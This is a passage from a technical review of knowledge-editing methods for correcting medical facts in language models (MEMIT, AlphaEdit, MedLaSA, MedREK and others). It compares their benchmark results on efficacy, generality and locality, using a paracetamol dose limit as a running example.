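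After MEMIT made 10,000 counterfactual edits to GPT-J, the model scored 98.9% on efficacy and 88.6% on generality (whether edits carry over to reworded questions), while its score on related subjects fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. After ROME made 10,000 edits one after another, the model scored about 50% on all three, which is no better than chance because the test compares two answers. But with only a few edits, ROME's edits carried over to reworded questions better than MEMIT's, probably because ROME enforces the new value exactly.

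A batch can't contain two edits with the same subject and relation but different objects. This is awkward for contraindications, because a drug often has several. A developer would have to combine them into a single target answer.

### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen facts

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to turn MEMIT's soft protection into the exact kind shown in the two-drug example. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and look for directions that those keys don't use, known as the null space. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update, so that in theory ΔW·K₀ = 0 and the protected facts keep their values. In the two-drug example, P would keep only the direction (0.6, −0.8). The full update is

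ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹,

where Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which also need protection, and the identity matrix I comes from a penalty on large changes.

That penalty can weaken the edit. With the two drugs, this formula leaves the similar drug untouched but closes only 26% of the gap for the edited one, compared with 50% with the penalty but no projection. The short keys in the example exaggerate the effect, but *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes how the projection also weakens edits in real models when the edit's key overlaps heavily with protected ones. Look-alike drugs are therefore the hardest case for this method as well.

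The protection isn't exact in practice either. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that a finite sample of keys gives only an approximate null space. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) argues that a true null space usually doesn't exist, because the sampled keys use every direction to some extent. AlphaEdit therefore treats the least-used directions as empty. Each edit then disturbs the protected facts slightly, and over 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model the disturbance grew, often exceeding MEMIT's.

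AlphaEdit nevertheless did far better than MEMIT in Fang and colleagues' own test of 2,000 sequential edits to that model, with an efficacy of 98.9% against 65.7%. The model's score on related subjects fell from 89.5% before editing to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and 51.6% with MEMIT. So even AlphaEdit made the model get many neighbouring facts wrong that it had previously got right.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in their *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores but found limits in conditions the original tests didn't cover. AlphaEdit worked on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2, possibly because those two models' layers are designed differently. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to about 50% in all four models they tested that far. GPT-J's efficacy had recovered to 97.8% by 10,000 edits, and they could not explain why. After about 5,000 edits, the 8-billion-parameter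 Llama-3 also did much worse on a test of refusing unsafe requests while answering harmless ones. Edited models produced incoherent text even when their efficacy was high, and Suresh and Hariharan couldn't tell whether the edits or a fault in the published code caused this.

A hospital correcting a few dozen facts would stay well short of 5,000 edits, and its choice of protected facts would probably matter more than the number of edits. A random sample from Wikipedia may contain few drugs that resemble the edited one, so a medical team would do well to add the keys for such drugs to K₀.

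### MedLaSA: the first medical method

Xu and colleagues introduced MedLaSA in 2024. It did less well in later tests and is now mainly of historical interest. MedLaSA adds a LoRA adapter to every layer and uses causal tracing to set a separate strength αˡ and rank rˡ (the narrow dimension of the adapter's matrices) for each layer l. Ordinary LoRA uses the same α and r throughout the model.

To set the strength, MedLaSA traces the fact and adds up the results for the tokens in the drug's name, one layer at a time. It rescales these sums so that the most important layer scores 1 and the least important scores 0. If Iˡ is a layer's score for this fact,

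αˡ = α₀ × Iˡ.

The rank depends on the layer's importance across the whole dataset. MedLaSA adds up the tracing results for all the facts, rescales them in the same way to get a score Jˡ, and rounds up:

rˡ = ⌈r₀ × Jˡ⌉.

The developer chooses α₀ and r₀. With α₀ = 24, the best setting in the paper's tests, a layer that scores 0.5 gets a strength of 12. The lowest-scoring layer gets 0, which switches its adapter off. With r₀ = 8, a layer with a dataset score of 0.3 gets a rank of 3, which is 8 × 0.3 = 2.4 rounded up.

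The strengths vary from question to question. Two wordings of a question should depend on the same layers, so the correction should apply to both. An unrelated question should depend on other layers, which the edit has changed less. In one published case, a question and its rewording depended mainly on layers 5 to 10, and an unrelated question on layers 15 to 20.

This design would take a lot of computation in a live system, because the model would apparently have to trace each new question before answering it. For a drug name of four tokens in a 32-layer model, that means 128 restored runs. Tracing also needs a known answer whose probability it can track. A patient's question doesn't supply one, although the unedited model's answer might serve instead.

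#### The two datasets

Xu and colleagues built two datasets to test the method. MedCF (Medical Counter Fact) contains 4,025 counterfactual edits, 801 of them for testing. The edits come from DRKG, a database of relations between drugs, diseases and other biomedical entities. The researchers picked each false target at random from the same database. ChatGPT wrote a question and a reworded version for each of the 17 types of relation, which left only 34 templates to check by hand.

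The MedFE (Medical Fact Explanation) dataset has 4,225 items, 841 of them for testing. Each item combines a medical entrance exam question with its correct answer, and the edit has to teach the model an expert's explanation. For example, one item states that adiponectin levels fall in obesity, and the model has to learn a passage about what this hormone does. ChatGPT reworded the facts, and the researchers checked every rewording.

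Neither MedCF nor MedFE tests whether editing can repair a dangerous error. The edits in MedCF replace a true fact with a false one, and those in MedFE teach the model a particular explanation whether or not its own was wrong.

Earlier benchmarks usually checked an edit's side effects with a single kind of question. Xu and colleagues used five:

| Locality test | What it asks about | Example for an edit that changes primaquine's side effect from nausea to stinging | Dataset |
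|---|---|---|---|
| Target distribution | Other facts with the answer that the edit replaced | Another drug that causes nausea | MedCF |
| Entity mapping | Other facts about the same subject | The disease that primaquine treats | MedCF |
| Structural similarity | Facts in a similar position in the database | A side effect of a drug with similar links | MedCF |
| Textual similarity | Facts with similar wording | A similarly worded question about another drug | Both |
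| Consistent topic | Exam questions on the same topic | None, since this test needs topic labels | MedFE |

#### Results on ChatDoctor-7B and Meditron-7B

The experiments used two medical models with 7 billion parameters each, ChatDoctor and Meditron, and tested every edit on its own. These are the main results on MedCF:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Other facts about the same drug or disease | Overall average |
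|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor-7B | ROME | 72.73% | 72.51% | 61.20% | 77.48% |
| ChatDoctor-7B | MEMIT | 82.20% | 82.03% | 62.12% | 83.54% |
| ChatDoctor-7B | Ordinary LoRA | 72.01% | 71.90% | 91.88% | 82.21% |
| ChatDoctor-7B | MedLaSA | 72.37% | 70.80% | 95.24% | 83.56% |
| Meditron-7B | MEMIT | 83.10% | 83.23% | 62.62% | 84.22% |
| Meditron-7B | MedLaSA | 72.37% | 71.06% | 94.84% | 83.42% |

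Efficacy and generality make up half of the overall average and the four locality tests make up the other half, so the test of other facts about the same subject counts for only an eighth. This is why MEMIT and MedLaSA have almost equal averages despite a gap of more than 30 points on that test. The gap should count for more, because a patient who has just asked about a drug's side effects may well ask next about its dose or its uses.

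Most of MedLaSA's advantage over MEMIT on this test seems to come from using adapters, since ordinary LoRA kept 91.88% of these answers in ChatDoctor. Scaling the adapters by causal tracing added about three percentage points.

Tracing helped more on MedFE. In ChatDoctor, MedLaSA scored 98.11% for efficacy and 93.58% for generality, compared with 94.45% and 88.56% for LoRA and 84.59% and 70.23% for MEMIT. Efficacy here is scored by matching tokens, so it isn't comparable with later scores for whole answers. MedLaSA's overall average was 91.26%, compared with 86.50% for LoRA and 83.27% for MEMIT. However, MEMIT preserved more answers on the same topic, 95.80% compared with MedLaSA's 89.25%.

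Another experiment on MedFE compared tracing with random and fixed settings. Its table appears to mix results from the two models, because the MedLaSA row matches the Meditron results and the fixed row matches LoRA on ChatDoctor. Tracing probably still helps, since random settings averaged 86.22%, well below MedLaSA's score on either model.

Stronger edits also caused more side effects. When Xu and colleagues put adapters on a single set of attention weights in ChatDoctor, efficacy was only 61.16%, but the model kept 98.48% of its answers on the same topic. With adapters on all seven sets of weights, efficacy rose to 98.70%, but the model kept only 87.66% of those answers.

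### Why MEMIT changed other facts about the same drug

MEMIT's strength and weakness on MedCF both come from how it links the key for a subject directly to a value that produces the new object. This suits short answers such as "stinging". But MEMIT computes the key from the drug's name with random text in front, so the key identifies the drug but holds very little information about the question. When someone later asks what primaquine treats, the name produces a similar key, the edited layers return the new value, and the answer shifts towards "stinging". ROME builds its keys the same way and scored about the same.

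Experiments on general facts support this explanation. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that ROME changes the model at the last token of the subject's name, often before the model has processed the words that specify which fact about the subject is wanted. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to give Lionel Messi's native language as Chinese, the model also gave his club as Shanghai Shenhua instead of FC Barcelona. When the paper tested other questions about an edited subject, the original answer remained more probable than the edit's new answer in only 41.1% of cases for GPT-2 XL and 53.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

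Word order can't be the whole explanation for MedCF, because a question such as "What side effect is caused by Primaquine?" mentions the relation before the drug. The averaged key would still lose most of the information about the relation.

Liu and colleagues also tried editing at the last token of the relation, in a later layer. In GPT-2 XL, this raised the score for other facts about the same subject from 41.1% to 78.5%, but generality fell from 96.4% to 71.5% and the score for other subjects fell from 76.0% to 68.6%. If the edit corrected a fact about a drug, the model would make fewer errors about that drug's other properties, but it would give the old answer to more rewordings of the question and make more mistakes about similar drugs.

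## Storing corrections outside the weights and inserting them when needed

An external-memory edit keeps each correction as an entry in a separate store, which avoids changing weights that other facts depend on. Each entry has a key that represents the question the correction answers and a value that steers the model to the new answer. The system compares each incoming question with every key. If the closest key passes a test, the system inserts that entry's value into the model's computation. Otherwise, the model answers as it would without the edit.

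The test can fail in two ways. An entry for paracetamol's daily limit should match a question about "APAP" but not one about ibuprofen.

### How GRACE, IKE, RECIPE, WISE and MEMOIR differ

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GRACE, a method that works inside one layer of the model and stores each correction as a key and a value. The key is the hidden state that reaches this layer at the end of the question the model got wrong. The value is a replacement hidden state, which an algorithm adjusts until the model gives the right answer. Each key also has a radius. If a new question's hidden state falls within the radius of the nearest key, GRACE replaces that hidden state with the stored value. A wider radius covers more rewordings of the original question but also more unrelated questions. When the radii of two entries with different answers would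 overlap, GRACE shrinks both to half the distance between the keys.

IKE, from *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023), puts the correction and worked examples in the model's input. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of example: those that repeat the new fact, those that apply it to a reworded question, and those that keep the old answer to a similar but unrelated question. The model has to infer from these examples whether the new fact applies. In that paper's test on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, efficacy and generality were above 99%, but locality was only 64%. For rare biomedical facts, Yi and colleagues instead found high locality and low generality, so the results depend heavily on the setup.

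*Lifelong Knowledge Editing for LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Continuous Prompt Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents RECIPE, which builds each key from the whole statement, including the answer. The value is a short learned prompt, made up of a few lists of numbers that go in front of the question as if they were extra words. A trained "knowledge sentinel" sets a different threshold for retrieving a correction for each question.

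*WISE* and *MEMOIR* store corrections in trained parameters added to one layer, so they count as weight edits under the definition used here. But they also need a test of whether a new question matches a stored correction. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) edits a copy of part of a layer. The model uses the copy if the copy's output differs from the original's by more than the smallest difference recorded for any edited question. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) adds an empty layer and writes each edit to a subset of its columns, chosen by which features the question activates most strongly. The model uses an edit's columns for a new question if the subset chosen for that question overlaps enough with the stored one.

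The *MEMOIR* experiments compared several methods after 1,000 sequential edits of general facts to an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model:

| Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 77% | 56% |
| GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% |

GRACE gave the right answer to every edited question but to only 37% of the reworded ones. In Mistral-7B, its generality was just 2%.

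### Medical facts with similar keys

Matching is harder in medicine because many questions differ only in the name of a drug or disease. In an example from *MedREK* (Xia, Lin and colleagues, 2025), RECIPE was given the question "Which drug is involved in a drug-drug interaction with Clofedanol?" and retrieved an entry that named ozanezumab as interacting with camostat. Clofedanol is a cough suppressant and camostat treats pancreatitis. Their names aren't alike, but the questions about them are otherwise identical.

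Xia and colleagues measured the problem as the share of stored items whose keys had a cosine similarity above 0.6 with at least one other key in the same batch. (Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.) This share grew with batch size and reached 51.09%. Some growth is inevitable because a larger batch gives each key more chances to resemble another. The benchmark, MedCF, may also exaggerate the overlap because it builds all its questions from 34 templates.

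Edits to general facts have a similar problem. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) examined cases in which a stored edit lies closer to an irrelevant question than to a rewording of the edited question. No radius can fix such a case, because any radius wide enough to include the rewording also includes the irrelevant question.

### How MedREK chooses an entry

MedREK, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to make keys easier to tell apart. It passes a text through RoBERTa, a small language model, and then through another small network that produces a single list of numbers. MedREK uses the same network for questions and keys, unlike RECIPE, which uses separate networks for questions and stored statements. Sharing the network should make a question's list of numbers close to that of its own key.

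MedREK also leaves the answer out of the key. For a triple such as (clofedanol, interacts with, a named drug), the key contains only the subject and relation. A user's question doesn't contain the answer, so including it would make the key less similar to the question.

Let q be the numbers for the question, kⱼ the stored key most similar to it, pⱼ that entry's value and t a learned threshold. The rule is

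insert pⱼ if q·kⱼ > q·t; otherwise insert nothing.

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding the results. Because q appears on both sides, the score a key must exceed depends on the question. Training pulls each question and its rewording towards the right key. It pulls unrelated questions, and questions whose own entry is missing, towards t.

Suppose the store holds corrected interactions for clofedanol and camostat, and someone asks the clofedanol question. With invented scores, the rule could lead to three outcomes:

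| Situation | Clofedanol key | Camostat key | Threshold | Inserted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys are distinct | 9 | 6 | 7 | Clofedanol entry | The model can give the corrected answer |
| The keys are too similar | 8.9 | 9 | 7 | Camostat entry | The model may give camostat's interaction |
| The wording is unusual | 6 | 5 | 7 | Nothing | The old error returns |

A prompt encoder produces the value pⱼ by converting the full triple, including the answer, into a learned prompt. It uses attention to tailor the prompt's tokens to the fact. The prompt is three tokens long for one benchmark and eight for the other. Once MedREK is trained, an edit takes 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 18.2 seconds for MEMIT and 16.8 for MedLaSA.

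### MedCF++ and MedVersa

Xia and colleagues wanted to test batch edits, but some questions in MedCF tested both efficacy and locality. In a batch, correctly changing an answer could therefore also count as a locality failure. They removed 275 such items, 47 of them from the test set, and called the resulting dataset MedCF++. Pharmacology makes up 71.8% of MedCF++.

They built the second benchmark, MedVersa, from medical entrance exam questions in 20 subjects. Each edit replaces the correct answer with one of the exam's wrong options. For example, one edit changes the treatment for multiple carboxylase deficiency from biotin to thiamine. Each locality question comes from the same subject as its edit. For this edit, the subject is paediatrics and the question is at what age infants usually start to make purposeful movements. Only 2.05% of MedVersa is pharmacology, and its locality questions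 aren't chosen to resemble the edit, so it is a weak test of confusion between similar drugs.

### Results for 1 to 100 edits

The tests used two medical models, Meditron-7B and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B. The overall score is the same average of editing success and locality that Xu and colleagues used. MedLaSA has scores only for single edits because it can't make batch edits.

| Model | Method | MedCF++: 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 100 | MedVersa: 1 edit | 10 | 50 | 100 |
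|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B | MEMIT | 82.9% | 81.5% | 78.5% | 77.6% | 78.9% | 76.9% | 75.9% | 74.7% |
| Meditron-7B | MedLaSA | 75.9% | – | – | – | 80.0% | – | – | – |
| Meditron-7B | RECIPE | 84.1% | 82.3% | 76.2% | 71.8% | 78.3% | 77.1% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Meditron-7B | MedREK | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.3% | 86.2% | 86.2% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | MEMIT | 69.9% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 61.2% | 76.1% | 73.9% | 69.2% | 65.0% |
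| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | MedLaSA | 66.2% | – | – | – | 76.3% | – | – | – |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | RECIPE | 84.6% | 82.9% | 78.0% | 73.4% | 75.3% | 73.9% | 69.0% | 65.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | MedREK | 88.3% | 88.2% | 87.7% | 86.8% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 82.7% |

MedREK had the highest score in every condition and lost at most 1.5 points as the number of edits rose from 1 to 100, while RECIPE lost 7 to 12. However, the scores for MEMIT and MedLaSA differ from those in Xu and colleagues' paper by more than the cleaning of MedCF can explain. For Meditron-7B, MedLaSA's score on facts that share the replaced answer fell from 95.71% to 80.11%, but the cleaning removed only 47 of 801 test items, which could account for less than one point of that drop. MEMIT's score on other facts about the same subject rose from 62.62% to 77.40%, but the removal could have raised it to about 66.5% at most. The two papers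 probably ran the methods differently, so the size of MedREK's lead over MEMIT and MedLaSA is uncertain.

Xia and colleagues also object that MedLaSA's tests relied on layer settings calculated in advance for every test question, including the rewordings, which a live system couldn't do.

The overall scores hide how many edits failed. With 100 edits, the separate measures were:

| Model and benchmark | Method | Efficacy | Generality | Locality |
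|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, MedCF++ | MEMIT | 76.4% | 66.4% | 83.9% |
| | RECIPE | 68.3% | 70.7% | 74.1% |
| | MedREK | 78.0% | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Meditron-7B, MedVersa | MEMIT | 70.3% | 49.2% | 89.7% |
| | RECIPE | 57.9% | 57.4% | 84.2% |
| | MedREK | 74.5% | 70.5% | 99.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MedCF++ | MEMIT | 51.4% | 45.8% | 73.9% |
| | RECIPE | 70.7% | 74.2% | 74.3% |
| | MedREK | 76.4% | 78.2% | 96.4% |
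| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, MedVersa | MEMIT | 55.7% | 45.2% | 79.5% |
| | RECIPE | 51.5% | 51.4% | 79.6% |
| | MedREK | 69.5% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

On these measures, about a fifth to a third of MedREK's edits still failed. Both benchmarks use counterfactual edits, so the failure rate for real corrections could differ.

#### Most failures come after the match

With 100 MedCF++ edits in Meditron-7B, MedREK retrieved the right entry for 99.74% of edited questions, but the model gave the intended answer to only 77.96%. So nearly all the failures happened after MedREK had found the correction. MedREK's efficacy on MedVersa was identical for 1 and 100 edits, which also suggests that retrieval caused few of the failures.

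RECIPE's efficacy on MedVersa didn't change with batch size either, so confusion between entries can't explain its low score there. On MedCF++, though, RECIPE did have trouble matching questions to entries. With 100 edits, it picked the right entry for about 75% of edited questions, the wrong one for about 7% and none for about 17%.

Xia and colleagues also removed parts of MedREK to see what each contributed. Efficacy on MedCF++ fell from 77.96% to 56.74% without the shared encoder, and to 73.17% without the attention-based prompt encoder. They didn't separately test the effect of leaving the answer out of the key.

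Corrections stored as readable text can fail in the same way. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) found that when its system retrieved only a few notes, the model often answered wrongly even with the relevant note in its input.

### Are external-memory edits safer?

These edits can't damage the original weights, and deleting an entry undoes its effect completely. A hospital could log which entry the system inserted for each question, which would make some errors easier to trace than after a weight edit. But the model can still answer incorrectly, and the system can miss a relevant correction or insert an irrelevant one.

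A missed match restores the old error without warning the user. MedREK had no missed matches in the 100-edit test, but that test was fairly easy. MedCF++ builds its questions from a small set of templates, so the encoder had probably seen the same wordings in training with other drug names. For MedVersa, an AI model reworded the questions under instructions to use "precise medical terminology", which few patients use. Neither benchmark therefore shows how often MedREK would miss a question in everyday language.

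A wrong match can insert a fact about another drug. If a question about ibuprofen matched the paracetamol entry, the model might give 4,000 mg as the limit, which is too much ibuprofen. In three locality tests with 100 edits, MedREK inserted an entry for 5 to 7% of questions that should have had none, while RECIPE did so for roughly 60 to 75%. Many of these insertions left the answer unchanged, so the locality scores are higher than these figures suggest.

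Even a low rate of wrong matches matters because most questions have nothing to do with an edit. Suppose a model receives 10,000 questions and 100 of them concern edited facts. At MedREK's rates for Meditron-7B on MedCF++, about 22 of those 100 would get the wrong answer, and about 230 of the other 9,900 would get a different answer than before the edits. The 230 would probably be lower in practice, since the benchmark deliberately includes unrelated questions that resemble the edits.

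Similar drug names add to the risk of applying a correction to the wrong drug. *Scaling Expert Feedback with Reflective Edit Propagation in Compositional Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested a system that spreads an expert's correction to related entries in a written database. An edit about tretinoin, an acne treatment, also retrieved entries for isotretinoin, and one about rutin, a plant compound, retrieved the cancer drug ibrutinib. Six of 159 edits caused all 139 mistaken retrievals, which led the system to rewrite 115 descriptions that were already correct. A later check caught the problem for only one of the six. The system searched text rather than editing a model's memory, but an external-memory edit could confuse the same names.

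A safeguard could identify the drug in the question using a dictionary of generic names, brand names and abbreviations, and block any entry about a different drug. This would have prevented the camostat entry from being inserted for the clofedanol question. MedREK's rule inserts at most one entry, so the safeguard wouldn't help with questions that need two corrections, such as whether someone can combine two drugs whose entries have both changed.

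## Choosing the text of the correction and checking that it took hold

Every editing method needs a target text, which can be as short as "4,000 mg" or as long as a paragraph explaining the limit. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of target text using MedEditBench, which they presented in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. Unlike MedCF and MedVersa, MedEditBench tests whether an edit can correct a mistake the model actually makes.

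### How MedEditBench chooses its questions

The questions come from two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, each with four options and a written explanation. MedMCQA draws on entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. MedExQA covers smaller fields such as clinical psychology and biomedical engineering. Chen and colleagues filtered the questions in four steps:

1. They gave the model each question together with its explanation, and dropped the question if the model still got it wrong. This removed questions whose explanation didn't support the official answer.
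2. They asked the remaining questions without the explanation and kept the ones the model got wrong. These are the errors to correct.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger AI model, used the explanations to write new questions. Some apply the same fact to a new patient, and others are off-topic.
4. They put the new questions to the unedited model, and kept the patient scenarios it got wrong and the off-topic questions it got right.

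Before editing, a model therefore scores 0% on the errors, 0% on the new scenarios and 100% on the off-topic questions. Chen and colleagues call the score on new scenarios generalisation and the score on off-topic questions retention. Their generalisation is closer to transfer than to generality, because a new patient case changes more than the wording.

The zeros make the results look better than they are. After editing, the researchers shuffled the answer options so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering the letter of the correct answer. A model that picked at random would then score 25%, and even an unedited model might get a few questions right in the new order.

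### Results for single edits

Chen and colleagues tested six methods on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. Five of the methods appeared in earlier sections. The sixth, AnyEdit, splits a long text into chunks and edits them in one after another. These are the results on the MedMCQA questions when the target text was just the right answer:

| Method | Llama-8B: efficacy | New scenarios | Retention | Llama-3B: efficacy | New scenarios | Retention | Qwen-7B: efficacy | New scenarios | Retention |
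|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6% | 41.6% | 70.8% | 14.4% | 33.7% | 52.9% | 44.0% | 36.0% | 77.0% |
| ROME | 32.7% | 29.6% | 61.6% | 25.7% | 25.1% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 19.3% | 56.0% |
| MEMIT | 28.3% | 25.2% | 64.8% | 25.0% | 23.0% | 48.5% | 47.0% | 30.0% | 57.0% |
| GRACE | 36.0% | 29.2% | 80.7% | 26.7% | 7.0% | 93.0% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 69.0% |
| AnyEdit | 36.6% | 25.5% | 78.9% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 78.1% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 83.0% |
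| AlphaEdit | 43.9% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 32.6% | 27.8% | 77.5% | 51.0% | 42.0% | 64.0% |

With the MedExQA questions included, efficacy passed 50% in only 3 of the 36 combinations of method, model and question set, all with Qwen. The highest was 66.0%, for LoRA on MedExQA. That set is small, apparently 46 to 60 questions per model, so its scores have a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points.

Many scores for new scenarios are close to the 25% expected from guessing. GRACE's 7.0% in Llama-3B is far lower, probably because its stored correction rarely switched on and the model kept choosing its old wrong answer.

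### A bare answer, a passage or a rationale

Chen and colleagues then repeated the edits with longer target texts. One was the human-written explanation, often taken from a textbook. The other was a rationale: the model received the question, the right answer and the explanation, and wrote out the reasoning from one to the other in steps. For the paracetamol error, the three texts might look like this:

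| Kind of text | Paracetamol example |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 4,000 mg |
| Passage | An adult can take at most eight 500 mg tablets of paracetamol, or 4,000 mg, in 24 hours. The limit covers all the medicines a person takes. An overdose can cause severe liver damage. People who weigh less than 50 kg may need a lower dose. |
| Rationale | Step 1: According to the reference, an adult can take at most eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours. Step 2: 8 × 500 mg is 4,000 mg. Step 3: 6,000 mg would be twelve tablets, four more than the limit, and could damage the liver. Answer: 4,000 mg. |

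Rationales worked best, raising the average of efficacy, generalisation and retention over that of bare answers by 7.7 percentage points in Llama-8B, 11.3 in Llama-3B and 6.3 in Qwen. These averages cover all six methods, but the published GRACE results for the two Llama models are identical to AnyEdit's, which looks like a copying error. Without GRACE, the gains are 8.6, 12.6 and 7.5 points.

The separate scores for Llama-8B show where the gains came from:

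| Method | Measure | Bare answer | Passage | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Efficacy | 46.6% | 54.7% | 66.5% |
| | New scenarios | 41.6% | 46.0% | 50.3% |
| | Retention | 70.8% | 72.7% | 70.8% |
| ROME | Efficacy | 32.7% | 45.3% | 52.8% |
| | New scenarios | 29.6% | 40.3% | 44.7% |
| | Retention | 61.6% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| AlphaEdit | Efficacy | 43.9% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| | New scenarios | 31.2% | 33.5% | 36.6% |
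| | Retention | 86.7% | 79.5% | 78.9% |

The passage alone produced 41 to 74% of the improvement in efficacy, which matters to anyone who would rather not use model-written text for the edit. With AlphaEdit, each of the two longer texts lowered retention by more than 7 points. Even in the best result here, the model was wrong in half of the new scenarios.

#### Why a bare answer often fails

Editing in an answer without a rationale can fail. In one published case, Llama-8B chose amalgam when asked which material dentists use in its pure form. The correct answer is gold. After MEMIT edited in the word "gold", the model's reasoning still led it back to amalgam. After a rationale edit, it chose gold and explained that gold resists corrosion and is compatible with the body.

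The same thing seems to happen more widely. In the main tests, the models had to reason before they answered. When Chen and colleagues told Llama-8B to give only its final answer, the efficacy of AlphaEdit's bare-answer edits rose from 43.9% to 62.3%, and ROME's rose from 32.7% to 52.8%. So these edits often changed the model's immediate answer but not the reasoning that leads to it. When the edits included rationales, AlphaEdit's efficacy rose only from 58.4% to 64.8%. LoRA's bare-answer edits did better when the model reasoned first.

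The test format also affected retention scores. AlphaEdit's bare-answer edits scored 86.7% when tested with reasoning and 64.8% without it. Since the edits were the same, some of the apparent damage to other knowledge probably comes from the test format. Testing the unedited model in both formats would show how much.

*Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) explains that models edited with a long passage have trouble recalling its facts in other contexts, especially facts that come late in the passage. During the edit, the model predicts each word from all the earlier words, so it can predict a late fact from that context without having learned it. In the paracetamol passage, the warning for people under 50 kg comes late, so it would be safer to give that warning its own edit and test it separately.

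### Scoring the explanations

Chen and colleagues also scored the edited models' explanations. Two of the scores, ROUGE-L and BLEU, measure how much an explanation's wording overlaps with the text used for the edit. For Llama-8B edited with LoRA, the two averaged 0.443 out of 1 after rationale edits and 0.137 after passage edits.

These scores are weak evidence of understanding. A model can reproduce a rationale it wrote in its own style more easily than a textbook passage. Word overlap also gives little weight to the most important words, so an explanation with 6,000 mg in place of 4,000 mg would score almost as well as a correct one.

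DeepSeek-V3 also graded each explanation from 1 to 5, based on its medical accuracy, logic, relevance and completeness and on whether it reached the right answer. Rationale edits generally received higher grades. Some evidence supports using an AI judge in medicine. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), automated grading agreed closely with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 judgements (0.930 out of 1). Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, which is a large part of a good explanation. Each judgement also covered one specific criterion, which gave the judge more guidance than it has when giving a whole explanation a single grade.

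### When the rationale is wrong

A rationale edit can add a new error to the model along with the correction. To estimate the risk, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 check 456 rationales against their source passages, and three people reviewed some of them. The check found unsupported or false claims in 6 of the rationales (1.3%), with rates from 0 to 4% depending on the model and question set.

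That figure may be too low. A rationale for an exam question usually explains why the other options are wrong, and the passage often doesn't mention those options. In one published example about PET scanners, the passage never mentions a collimator, but the rationale wrongly states that it helps to focus radiation onto the detector. A collimator blocks radiation that arrives from the wrong direction. A rationale about paracetamol could similarly give the correct dose limit but wrongly add that exceeding it for a day or two is harmless.

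A pharmacist or doctor should therefore read every rationale before the edit and delete any claim that the source doesn't support. This would take little time for a few dozen corrections. Using a stronger model to write the rationales may also help. On 100 questions per model, rationales from DeepSeek-V3 gave better average results than self-written ones in five of six comparisons. Chen and colleagues still favour self-written rationales because a hospital wouldn't have to send sensitive data to an outside model, but a published dose limit isn't sensitive.

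### Damage from 50 and 100 edits

A hospital would usually need more than one correction. Chen and colleagues made up to 100 sequential edits and tested the models on the edited facts and on general benchmarks. LoRA, one of the best methods for single edits, fell to almost zero on the medical questions after 50 to 100 edits, while AlphaEdit declined the least.

The table shows the effect of rationale edits on two general benchmarks. TriviaQA tests factual recall, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

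| Model | Benchmark | Before | AlphaEdit, 50 edits | AlphaEdit, 100 edits | MEMIT, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | TriviaQA | 51.9% | 50.1% | 48.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 77.9% | 76.7% | 76.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3B | TriviaQA | 33.8% | 31.6% | 27.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3B | GSM8K | 64.6% | 65.4% | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-7B | TriviaQA | 32.4% | 33.7% | 35.3% | 27.7% | 21.8% |
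| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 81.9% | 82.1% | 83.6% | 65.9% | 1.1% |

After 50 MEMIT edits, the Llama models produced nonsense such as random punctuation. Yet Llama-3B scored 51.5% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, up from 49.7% before editing. Evidently, a model can be broken without its score falling on some benchmarks.

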